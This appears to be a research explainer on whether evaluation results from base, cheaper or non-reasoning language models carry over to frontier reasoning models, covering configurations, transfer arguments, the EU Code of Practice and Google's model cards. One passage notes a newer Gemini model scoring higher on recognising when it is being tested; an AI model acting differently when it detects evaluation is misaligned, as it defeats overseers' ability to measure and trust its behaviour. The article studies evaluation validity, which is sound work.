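# Can tests of base models stand in for frontier reasoning models?

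## Base, instruct and reasoning models, and what decides which one answers

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies and research groups offer several versions of each model at different prices, and the newest versions usually write out their reasoning at length before they answer. An evaluation tests one version in one setup, but readers often want to know about a different one, either the model they use or the strongest one available. Whether a result from the tested version supports a claim about the other depends on how the two differ.

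*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, describes a hypothetical case in which a finding is applied to a model that was not tested. Researchers run a clinical study on GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model that answers without a reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer). They test it without worked examples, tools or web search. Their abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a news article turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads either one applies it to the reasoning model on her own computer. She could still be right, since the audit did not rerun any study on a stronger model, but the clinical study gives her no direct evidence about the model she uses. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their corpus draw conclusions about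 "AI" as a category.

### How a model is made

The Olmo 3 family is useful for studying the training stages because the Allen Institute for AI released its data and intermediate versions, and because its ordinary and reasoning models come from the same base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

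Developers first pretrain a model by splitting a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting the weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. Formally, this maximises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. The Olmo team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then did "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, maths and general knowledge, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's combined maths score from 23.5 to 59.8. A shorter stage then trained the model to handle longer documents. The team deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining data, so even their base model has seen examples of what later instruction and reasoning training teaches.

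Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. A chat template, a set of fixed markers, shows where the user's text ends and the response begins. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only its predictions of the response tokens count in training (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). The Olmo branches separate at this stage. The responses for Olmo 3 Think contain long reasoning traces, which the team generated with two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team removed any reasoning traces from the examples.

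The next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. For Think, the team took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, rather than asking people to choose. The team wanted this contrast to improve reasoning and reports gains that further imitation did not give.

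The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then uses each score minus the group's mean to make above-average responses more likely. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if not. For code, it runs test cases. General chat has no reference answer, so another language model grades the responses.

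Olmo 3's reasoning model (Think) and instruct model (Instruct) are both trained with RL, so RL alone does not distinguish them. Instruct has a lower cap on response length (8,000 tokens at the smaller size, against 32,000 for Think). Training after SFT, including RL, raised the 32-billion Instruct model's score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 8.2 to 57.9. Instruct has also had some reasoning training, because the team started it from Think's SFT checkpoint. They did so because this "warm start" raised a trial version's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compare the two branches and warn that they differ in data and objectives, so a difference between them does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

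The team also trained a set of models called RL-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, skipping the two stages in between.

### Four kinds of model

A *pretrained base model* has had only pretraining, which here includes midtraining. An *instruct model* has been further trained to follow instructions, and it answers without a long reasoning trace. A *reasoning model* has been trained, usually with RL, to write a trace before its answer. A *hybrid model* is one set of weights that can answer with reasoning on or off, or at several levels of effort. Anthropic introduced the hybrid model under that name with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and the open Qwen3 models have a similar switch.

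Suppose a model is given the question "A coat costs £80 after a 20% discount. What was the full price?" The right answer is £100. The responses below are invented but typical of each kind of model.

- The pretrained base model continues the text in any way that fits. It may write "£100", or add a second exercise about a pair of shoes. It may also write "£96" and then explain why this is a common mistake. Chan and colleagues give an example of this last kind, and point out that good textbooks contain such passages.
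- The instruct model replies that the coat cost £100, perhaps with one line of working.
- The reasoning model first writes a trace. It might add 20% to £80 and get £96, check that 20% off £96 leaves £76.80, drop that approach, and divide 80 by 0.8. Then it gives the answer, £100. In many products the user sees only this last part.
- The hybrid model gives the short reply or the long one, depending on a setting.

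On a question this easy the last three end in the same place. The difference shows on problems where a first attempt usually fails.

"Reasoning off" can mean several things. *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) counts any model with an explicit reasoning stage as a reasoning model and compares each with a "non-thinking counterpart", which is sometimes the same weights with reasoning switched off and sometimes a separate chat model from the same pretrained base. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes experiments on Olmo 3 Think models prefilled with an empty reasoning block so that they answer directly. These models have had all the reasoning training but produce no reasoning trace, and their weights differ from those of Olmo 3 Instruct. A result from one of these setups may not hold in the others.

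### Two meanings of "base model"

In the strict sense, which Chan and colleagues use, a base model has had only pretraining. Many authors use the term more loosely for whatever model they started from, and in product discussions it often means the ordinary, non-reasoning version.

Two papers use "base model" both for a pretrained model and for one that has already been instruction-tuned. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study how reasoning training affects the refusal of harmful requests. The "base model" in their main results is Qwen-32B-instruct, and they explain in a caption that they mean the model before reasoning training. Elsewhere, they write about eliciting reasoning from "base pre-trained" models. Latif and colleagues use both senses in a single caption, where they apply the term to the common ancestor of the Olmo 3 branches and to an instruction-tuned version of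 Qwen2.5-3B.

A conclusion can reverse depending on which sense of "base model" is meant. In Latif and colleagues' tests of the Olmo 3 family, the final Think model gave unsafe answers less often than the pretrained base model but more often than the final Instruct model. The claim "the reasoning model is less safe than the base model" is therefore false in the strict sense of "base model" and true in the loose one. When the term appears in an abstract, readers have to check the methods section for the name of the checkpoint. If that name includes "instruct" or "chat", the model is usually a base model only in the loose sense.

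### Between the user and the weights

People use a model's weights through a product or a programming interface (API). Several choices made there, some by the user and some by the provider, determine what answers them.

Providers sell different models or reasoning settings to different groups of users, in levels called *tiers*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, presents GPT-6 Astra as the most capable, GPT-6.1 Sol as close to it at a lower cost, and GPT-6 Luna as the fastest and cheapest. A consumer product can also choose between models automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a *router*, a component that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. It chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini"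 versions answered instead. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models, so the same question could reach a different model a month later. The FlagEval team lists this kind of routing among the things that make its results harder to reproduce.

A single model often has an *effort setting* that controls how much reasoning it does. OpenAI's API guide lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. A separate switch selects a "pro" mode that does more work on each request. The hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. These tokens count toward the same output limit as the visible answer, so a low limit can end a response before any answer appears. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. An evaluator who keeps a limit of a few hundred tokens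 from an older study may record empty responses as failures.

If the reasoning effort isn't set, the model uses its default, which can change between versions. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference page, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while earlier reasoning models default to medium effort. GPT-5.5 defaults to medium again. A researcher who runs the same script on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 without setting the effort would test GPT-5.1 without reasoning and the other two with it, and could easily blame GPT-5.1's lower score on the model instead of the setting.

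The *system prompt* is text that the provider or an app developer puts before the user's message, and it can shift how often a model refuses. Latif and colleagues write the distribution of responses as π_θ(y | x, s), where the response y depends on the weights θ, the request x and the system context s. An evaluation that reports only the model's name specifies θ at best and leaves out s.

*Tools* such as web search can matter more than anything else on the list. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct correctly answered 3.3% of a set of factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark without tools, and about 79% with search and browsing. Some providers also run classifiers alongside the model. OpenAI uses them on GPT-5.6 to detect cyber and biology misuse, and they can block a response that the model alone would have completed.

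These settings are not always independent. In one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions only when reasoning effort is set to "none". With reasoning on, developers also have to leave out the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero for the non-reasoning run therefore cannot do the same for the reasoning run.

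Finally, which model answers depends on the *dated version*. A short model name can be an alias. For example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to gpt-5.6-sol. The weights behind an interface can also change. In 2025, DeepSeek replaced V3 and R1 with V3.1 on the same interface, and the FlagEval team turned to outside hosts for some of its DeepSeek tests.

A *configuration* is the combination of model version, reasoning setting, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and date. An evaluation tests a specific configuration, but papers seldom report it in full. Gringras and Salahshoor found that, among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

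### Older, cheaper, or not reasoning

The doctor in the opening case may be using GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4o mini differs from it in three ways, and the phrase "an outdated model" describes only one of them.

*Older against newer* is a difference in release date, which Gringras and Salahshoor call temporal lag. They measure it between the tested model and the best model available at the time of the test.

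A study can test a weaker model than it needs to, even on the day it is run, because cheaper and stronger models are on sale at the same time. For example, GPT-4o mini was already weaker than GPT-4o when both were available. Gringras and Salahshoor count a "tier lag" when a model from the same family, released within 90 days of the tested one, scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

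Some models can run with reasoning on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor class this choice as configuration, along with tools, prompts and sampling settings.

Published comparisons rarely separate the three. Gringras and Salahshoor give a worked example of how much capability remains after each shortcut, and put the factor for reasoning at 0.90. They acknowledge that this figure also includes a change of model, from Claude Opus 4.6 to the older Claude Opus 4. Their factor for tier has a similar flaw, since it compares Opus 4 with a Sonnet model of the previous generation.

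A hybrid model gives the cleanest comparison for reasoning, because its weights stay fixed while the reasoning setting changes. Latif and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3 at four sizes. Outside researchers can do the same with GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's interface rejects requests to those models that set effort to "none". The closest they can get with Astra is comparing low effort with max. To test an OpenAI model without reasoning, they have to use a cheaper or older one, which then differs from Astra in at least two ways at once.

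## When a result on one model supports a claim about another

Anyone who tests GPT-4o mini and draws a conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra needs a premise about how the two differ. Call the configuration that the researchers tested the *stand-in*, and the configuration that the conclusion is about the *target*. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. On some measure, such as the percentage of questions failed, the stand-in's result is S.
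2. The target's result on the same measure is S + D, where D is the *gap* between them.
3. The claim is true for every plausible value of D.
4. So the claim is true of the target.

The experiment establishes step 1, and step 2 is true by definition. Step 3 needs evidence from outside the experiment, showing either that D is small or which sign it has (for example, that the target fails less often).

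A result supports the claim that the target's rate exceeds some level c only if S + D exceeds c for every plausible D. If the plausible gaps range from L to U, that claim requires S + L > c, and the claim that the rate is below c requires S + U < c. Nobody knows D exactly without testing the target, so researchers have to estimate its range from other pairs of models or from a small test of the target.

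A claim that does not meet the criterion is unsupported, but it may still be true.

### Rates, rankings and other claims

In this invented example, a research group gives an instruct model 1,000 medical questions, and it fails 12% of them. The group wants to claim that a newer reasoning model fails more than 10%. Earlier comparisons suggest that the reasoning model's failure rate could be anything from 10 points lower to 1 point higher, which puts it between 2% and 13%. The claim is true only if D, the reasoning model's failure rate minus the instruct model's, is above −2 points, and most of the plausible range is below that. When the group tests the reasoning model, it fails 3% of the questions, so D is −9 points and the claim is false. The earlier results did support a weaker claim, that the reasoning model fails more than 1% of the questions, because its lowest plausible failure rate was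 2%.

Suppose the group also tried a second prompt, which tells the model to list any missing information before it answers. This cuts the instruct model's failures from 12% to 8% and the reasoning model's from 3% to 2%. The second prompt is better on both models, so the ranking of the prompts survives a gap that ruined the claim about the rate. For prompts A and B, the difference on the target is

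(S_A − S_B) + (D_A − D_B),

which here is 4 − 3 = 1 point. The level of each gap cancels out, and only the difference between the two gaps matters.

That difference can still be large enough to reverse the ranking. If the second prompt helps the instruct model mainly by making it reason before it answers, a reasoning model gains little from it, because it reasons anyway. The second prompt might even distract the reasoning model, which might then fail 3% of the time with the first prompt and 4% with the second.

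Whether a result holds for both models also depends on how the group words the effect. The second prompt happens to prevent a third of failures in both models, but it prevents 4 failures in every 100 questions only in the instruct model.

| Claim about the target | What must hold for every plausible gap |
|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | S + D > 0 |
| The rate exceeds c | S + D > c |
| The rate is below c (an upper bound) | S + D < c |
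| Prompt A fails more often than prompt B | (S_A − S_B) + (D_A − D_B) > 0 |
| A change to the model or prompt lowers the rate | The rate after the change, plus its gap, is below the rate before the change, plus its gap |

Rankings of models are harder to transfer than rankings of prompts. If one company's cheap model beats another's, its flagship may still lose, because the performance gap between cheap model and flagship can differ between the two companies, which may have trained their flagships in quite different ways.

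A single confirmed success by any model, however old, proves that AI can do a task. But "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" means that every model fails at it, and a failure by GPT-4o mini is evidence about only that model.

### When a result can move to a new population

Statisticians call this problem *external validity* and usually discuss it for people rather than models. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the standard literature consists mainly of "threats", explanations of what might go wrong when a result moves to a new setting. It rarely gives "licensing assumptions", the formal conditions that justify the move. They suggest that researchers prefer threats because citing them looks prudent, while an explicit assumption invites criticism. "Newer models may behave differently" is a threat, whereas a stated range for D is a licensing assumption that readers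 can dispute.

Pearl and Bareinboim define *transportability* as a licence to transfer causal effects from experiments in one population to another where researchers can only observe. Their *selection diagram* has arrows from causes to effects and a marker at each variable that may work differently in the two populations. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), an effect is transportable exactly when the rules of causal calculus can turn it into an expression where the markers appear only in terms that need no experiment. Researchers can then estimate those terms by observing the new population.

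The simplest case is a difference in age. If two populations differ only in their age distributions, the effect within each age group carries over, and only the weights change:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that an experimenter set the treatment to x, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks the new population.

The same formula works for a language model when the configuration stays the same and only the questions change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model fails 20% of questions about drug doses and 5% of other medical questions. In a study with equal numbers of each, the failure rate is 12.5%. In a clinic where 10% of the questions are about doses, the expected rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. This estimate requires counting how many of the clinic's questions are about doses, but not rerunning the experiment.

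A change of model doesn't fit this formula. The two models may respond differently to the same question, so the difference between them can affect the outcome directly. Reweighting the stand-in's results by question type, user or language doesn't correct for this. Without a further assumption about how the models differ, the target's rate can only be learned from the target's own results.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

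Medical researchers often have to make such a further assumption. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as strokes. Trials with surrogates are faster and cheaper, and researchers usually test a cheap model for the same reasons. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review the methods statisticians have developed since 1989 to decide whether a surrogate is good enough.

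Ross Prentice began this work in 1989. On his definition, a surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. He turned this into three conditions:

- Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment gives no further information about the risk of the true outcome. In symbols, λ(t | surrogate, treatment) = λ(t | surrogate), where λ is the risk of the outcome at time t.
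- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- A treatment effect on the surrogate changes the average risk of the true outcome.

For language models, the stand-in's result is the surrogate, the target's result is the true outcome, and a new prompt is the treatment. The first condition then requires that the prompt has no effect on the target beyond what its effect on the stand-in predicts. A prompt that changes how a reasoning model uses its trace breaks this condition if the stand-in writes no trace, because the prompt could have a large effect on the target and none on the stand-in.

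The first condition is hard to meet even in medicine. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Statisticians therefore turned to measuring how good a surrogate is. One of their measures, the *surrogate threshold effect*, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the true outcome also improves. Like the S + D criterion, it requires an effect large enough to allow for the uncertainty in going from one measure to the other.

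Weir and Taylor also distinguish patient-level association, where people with a better surrogate value tend to have a better outcome, from trial-level association, where treatments that improve the surrogate more tend to improve the outcome more. They quote guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which warns that the patient-level association is not sufficient by itself. A person's general health can affect both measurements, even if changing one has no effect on the other.

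Correlations across past models have the same weakness. Suppose that in twenty earlier pairs, each made up of a company's cheap model and its flagship, the cheap model's failure rate closely predicted the flagship's. The companies trained both models in each pair on similar data with similar methods, which could explain the whole correlation. If a company then adds a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning traces only to its next flagship, the flagship's failure rate can change while the cheap model's stays the same. A prediction based on the twenty pairs can look precise and still be wrong, because none of them included the new stage.

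Better evidence would come from pairs of models that differ in the same way as the new pair. For claims about the effect of a prompt or safety method, the closest counterpart to trial-level evidence comes from trying several prompts or methods on both models and checking whether those that help the stand-in most also help the target most.

### A stronger model's failure as an upper bound

Sometimes it is enough to know the sign of D without estimating its size. Suppose a company tests its strongest model on a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, and the model fails even with good tools and expert help. If a cheaper sibling is no better at the task, it will fail too. Here the stand-in is the stronger model and D is zero or negative, so if S is below the danger level c, S + D is as well.

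If a weaker model completes a task, a model that is stronger at that task probably can too. But the weaker model's failure doesn't show that the stronger one would fail.

"Stronger" has to mean stronger at the task in question, and neither a higher average score nor more reasoning guarantees that. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports cyber tests with and without Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer. Once the testers accounted for the cost of the extra computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computation, the Deep Think results did not suggest greater capability. An evaluator who tested only the mode with the most reasoning, assuming it was the most capable, could have underestimated the model.

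Why the strong model failed also matters. If it refused, the result is about its safeguards, and a related model with weaker safeguards might comply. If the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, the result does not even set an upper limit on what the strong model itself can do.

The bounding argument applies to ability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw it out. It does not apply to tendencies, meaning what the model does in ordinary use, such as how often it refuses, invents facts or follows harmful instructions. Developers change tendencies through their choice of training data and rewards, and a tendency can become more or less common as ability increases. For example, the Olmo 3 Think model ranks between the pretrained base model and the Instruct model on unsafe answers.

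As Google's Flash models, the faster and cheaper line in its Gemini family, have become more capable, their results on a safety test have both improved and worsened. The automated test measures how often each model breaks Google's safety policies across several languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the July 2026 release did 5.45 percentage points better than its predecessor. Two releases later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports a result 5.4 points worse than the previous model's. Google presents both releases as improvements in coding and knowledge work. It also says that the failures its reviewers checked by hand were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so the true changes may be smaller. But nobody could have predicted the direction of either change just from knowing that the new model was more capable.

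### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, includes a version of the bounding argument. Companies can choose to rely on the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to fall under the Act's rules on "systemic risk". These providers can treat a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model" by comparing it with a "safe reference model".

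The reference model must meet three conditions. First, either the provider put it on the market before the chapter was published, or the full risk assessment found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that providers know this about their own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

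The new model then qualifies if all of the following hold:

- The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise than with the reference model.
- On every relevant lightweight benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
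- There are no known differences in design, capabilities, propensities, access to tools and systems, or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The provider applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model can qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation risk. The provider must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, which serves the same purpose as a range for D. It must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

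The benchmark condition limits the sign of D for capabilities. The last condition extends the comparison to tendencies such as misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and hallucination, which the Code calls "propensities" and lists separately from capabilities. This division is sound, but the benchmark condition requires scores, while the condition on propensities only excludes *known* differences. A provider that has never measured a propensity in the new model has no known difference to report, although the clause on "other reasonable grounds" may cover obvious cases.

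The first condition for reference models has another weakness, because it lets a model that was on sale before 10 July 2025 serve as a reference without having completed the full assessment. The provider could then show that the new model is no more capable than the old one (evidence about D) but have no adequate measurement of the old one's risk (evidence about S).

A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluations, and its provider does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it for monitoring after release. An incorrect judgement about the gap is therefore less likely to be found, because outsiders do less testing.

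### Google's Pro and Flash model cards

Google has made this kind of argument publicly since late 2025, under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each critical level has a lower "alert threshold" that serves as an early warning.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in these areas, and the model reached no critical level. The results appeared in November 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) applied the bounding argument in its simplest form. Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", so Google relied on Pro's results and approved Flash for release.

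Flash was comparable to Pro overall and ahead on some benchmarks, including MMMU Pro (questions with images) and Toolathlon (use of software tools), according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025). Neither benchmark tests knowledge of weapons, so Google's conclusion could still be right. But that conclusion depends on Flash being weaker in the dangerous areas specifically, and the card gives no comparison for those areas.

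In February 2026 Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro directly and found that it had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. It was below the alert thresholds in the other areas. When a frontier model has not reached an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before its next regular round of testing will not reach the critical level. It calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer".

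In May 2026, Google changed its argument and stopped describing Flash as less capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) says that Flash "excels at agents and coding" but shows no material increase in performance over 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers. Because earlier models had already passed the alert threshold for cyber, Google ran extra cyber tests and found Flash below the critical level. It gave the same reasons for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, and Google DeepMind's card for a smaller model, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, also starts from the evaluation of 3.1 Pro.

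By July, Google's own benchmark table had cast doubt on the comparison with 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, where 3.1 Pro scored 12%. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, it scored 63.9% against 3.1 Pro's 42.6%. Machine-learning research is one of the areas the framework covers, but Google had judged 3.1 Pro in that area with a different benchmark, RE-Bench. Google DeepMind gave no RE-Bench score for 3.6 Flash, so readers could not check the claim of no material increase.

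Google tested its next release, the August model, directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no critical level and stayed below the alert threshold for speeding up machine-learning research. This gives the July decision some support after the fact. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and the newer model scored higher on nearly every benchmark in the card, so its result is a reasonable upper bound for the older model's.

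The August tests also show that a bound from an older Pro model can stop holding within six months. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons in February, and 3.7 Flash reached it in August. The newer model was also stronger than 3.1 Pro on situational awareness, which includes recognising when it is being tested. Google revised its framework in April, so the two sets of tests may not match exactly. The safety buffer worked as Google intended, since 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, though less of the buffer remained.

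In September, Google relied on results from 3.7 Flash to approve Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models are closely related, so D is probably small. But 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both CBRN and cyber, so S is closer to c and a smaller increase would matter. For 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, Google did extra cyber testing after an alert threshold was passed. For 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind reports only that its assessments found no material increase in the areas covered. It does not publish the scores or how far 3.7 Flash was below the critical levels.

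## What testing a pretrained base model can and cannot show

A pretrained base model is less like a frontier reasoning model than one of Google's Flash models is like the next, because the base model has had none of the training that follows pretraining. Researchers still often test base models. Chan and colleagues list 23 studies of reasoning that used pretrained base models, and 12 of them tested no instruct model. The list is a set of examples, so the proportion may not hold for the field. However, some of the 12 studies draw conclusions about language models in general.

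Chan and colleagues think these conclusions are unreliable, because a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer correctly. Other researchers argue that a base model already has most of the ability a reasoning model displays, and that ordinary tests fail to bring it out. In the rest of this section, "base model" has its strict sense.

### Plausible text and correct answers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Chan and colleagues compare base models to image classifiers trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If someone used these classifiers to guess patients' gender and found that they did worse on older patients, the result would give no reason to expect the same bias in a classifier trained to recognise gender. Likewise, a reasoning error in a base model gives no reason to expect the same error after developers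 train the model to answer correctly.

Chan and colleagues' main example is a multiple-choice question that ends with "Answer:". A base model might continue with "C", which is wrong, and then explain why C is incorrect. This is a fine way to continue a textbook, and they found passages like it in a pretraining corpus from the OLMo project, including a faulty solution to a Bayesian inference problem presented as a mistake to avoid. But automatic scoring usually compares only the first letter with the key, so it marks the answer wrong even if the explanation is entirely correct.

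When a base model gives a wrong answer, it could be because the model can't solve the problem or because it was continuing the text in some other way, and the score does not separate the two. Chan and colleagues call this the *instruction-following confound*.

A right answer can also mislead, because a simple copying rule can produce it. One of the researchers' prompts reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid conclusion is "Sam made dinner." They then change the second sentence to "Sam made dinner." The conclusion "Ann had lunch" does not follow from this version, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann had not had lunch. A model could produce both endings by writing the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that came after it.

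Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models completed most prompts as the copying rule predicts, whether or not the conclusion was valid. A researcher who used only one kind of prompt might have concluded that the models reason logically (from the valid prompts) or commit a systematic fallacy (from the invalid ones).

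The outputs in the experiment match a copying rule, but that doesn't show that the models use one. The experiment included no instruct models, so it can't show whether later training removes the pattern. The argument on that point rests on the difference in training objectives.

Chan and colleagues accept that the boundary between pretraining and later training is blurred, because developers now mix instructions and worked answers into pretraining data, as the Olmo 3 team did. But they argue that pretraining data still includes wrong answers, whereas developers choose later training data to exclude them. Putting solved examples in the prompt helps signal that a correct answer should follow, but a model may copy the examples' format, or how often each answer appears in them, without doing the reasoning.

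### Many tries at the same problem

The opposing case starts from what happens when researchers let a model try repeatedly. Their measure is *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries (pass@64) is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The model would usually fail the same problem on an ordinary test, which allows only one try.

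For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average over its problems, and the average success rate alone does not determine it. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem per try, pass@64 is 73%. If it has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, the average is still 2%, but pass@64 is only 46%.

Real benchmarks look more like the uneven case. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, on the AIME 2025 competition. It solved 7.4% of the problems on a single try and 53.3% within 256 tries. If it had had a 7.4% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 256 tries, so it must have had almost no chance on many of them.

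### The case that reasoning training brings out existing ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers. For maths, the base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other groups had already applied RL to these models without fine-tuning them first. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

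The RL versions did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as the number of tries, k, rose into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL version solved.

Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of tries. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL version for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL version for 4 of 6. The team also measured how probable the RL version's solutions were under the base model, and found that they were among the responses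 the base model tends to give, though they checked only two problems.

Yue and colleagues started their code and image experiments from instruct models or from a model already trained on reasoning traces, so those results are not direct evidence about pretraining alone.

The team found that *distillation*, which means fine-tuning on reasoning traces from a stronger model, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept scoring clearly higher than its base model as k increased, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems the base model could not.

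Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found a similar split by looking inside the models. They sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds, depending on the model. Typical reasoning steps include checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction that produces the behaviour when added to the base model's internal activity. They then ran the base and reasoning models together, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, a classifier picked a kind of step and the researchers added the matching direction.

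On average across three maths tests, this steering closed 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained only with RL, and 11% for four distilled models. For QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, it closed about 20%. The effect was largest on easy problems. With the 32-billion-parameter RL pair, steering raised the base model's GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. Steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than no steering, so the particular directions mattered.

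Steering recovered 76% of the gap on average, but only 49% to 60% for the two largest RL pairs on the two harder tests, the results most relevant to frontier models. The method also requires the finished reasoning model to determine when to steer, so it can't be used to predict what a base model will do after training that hasn't happened yet. Venhoff and colleagues say the low figure for distilled models might reflect the limits of their method.

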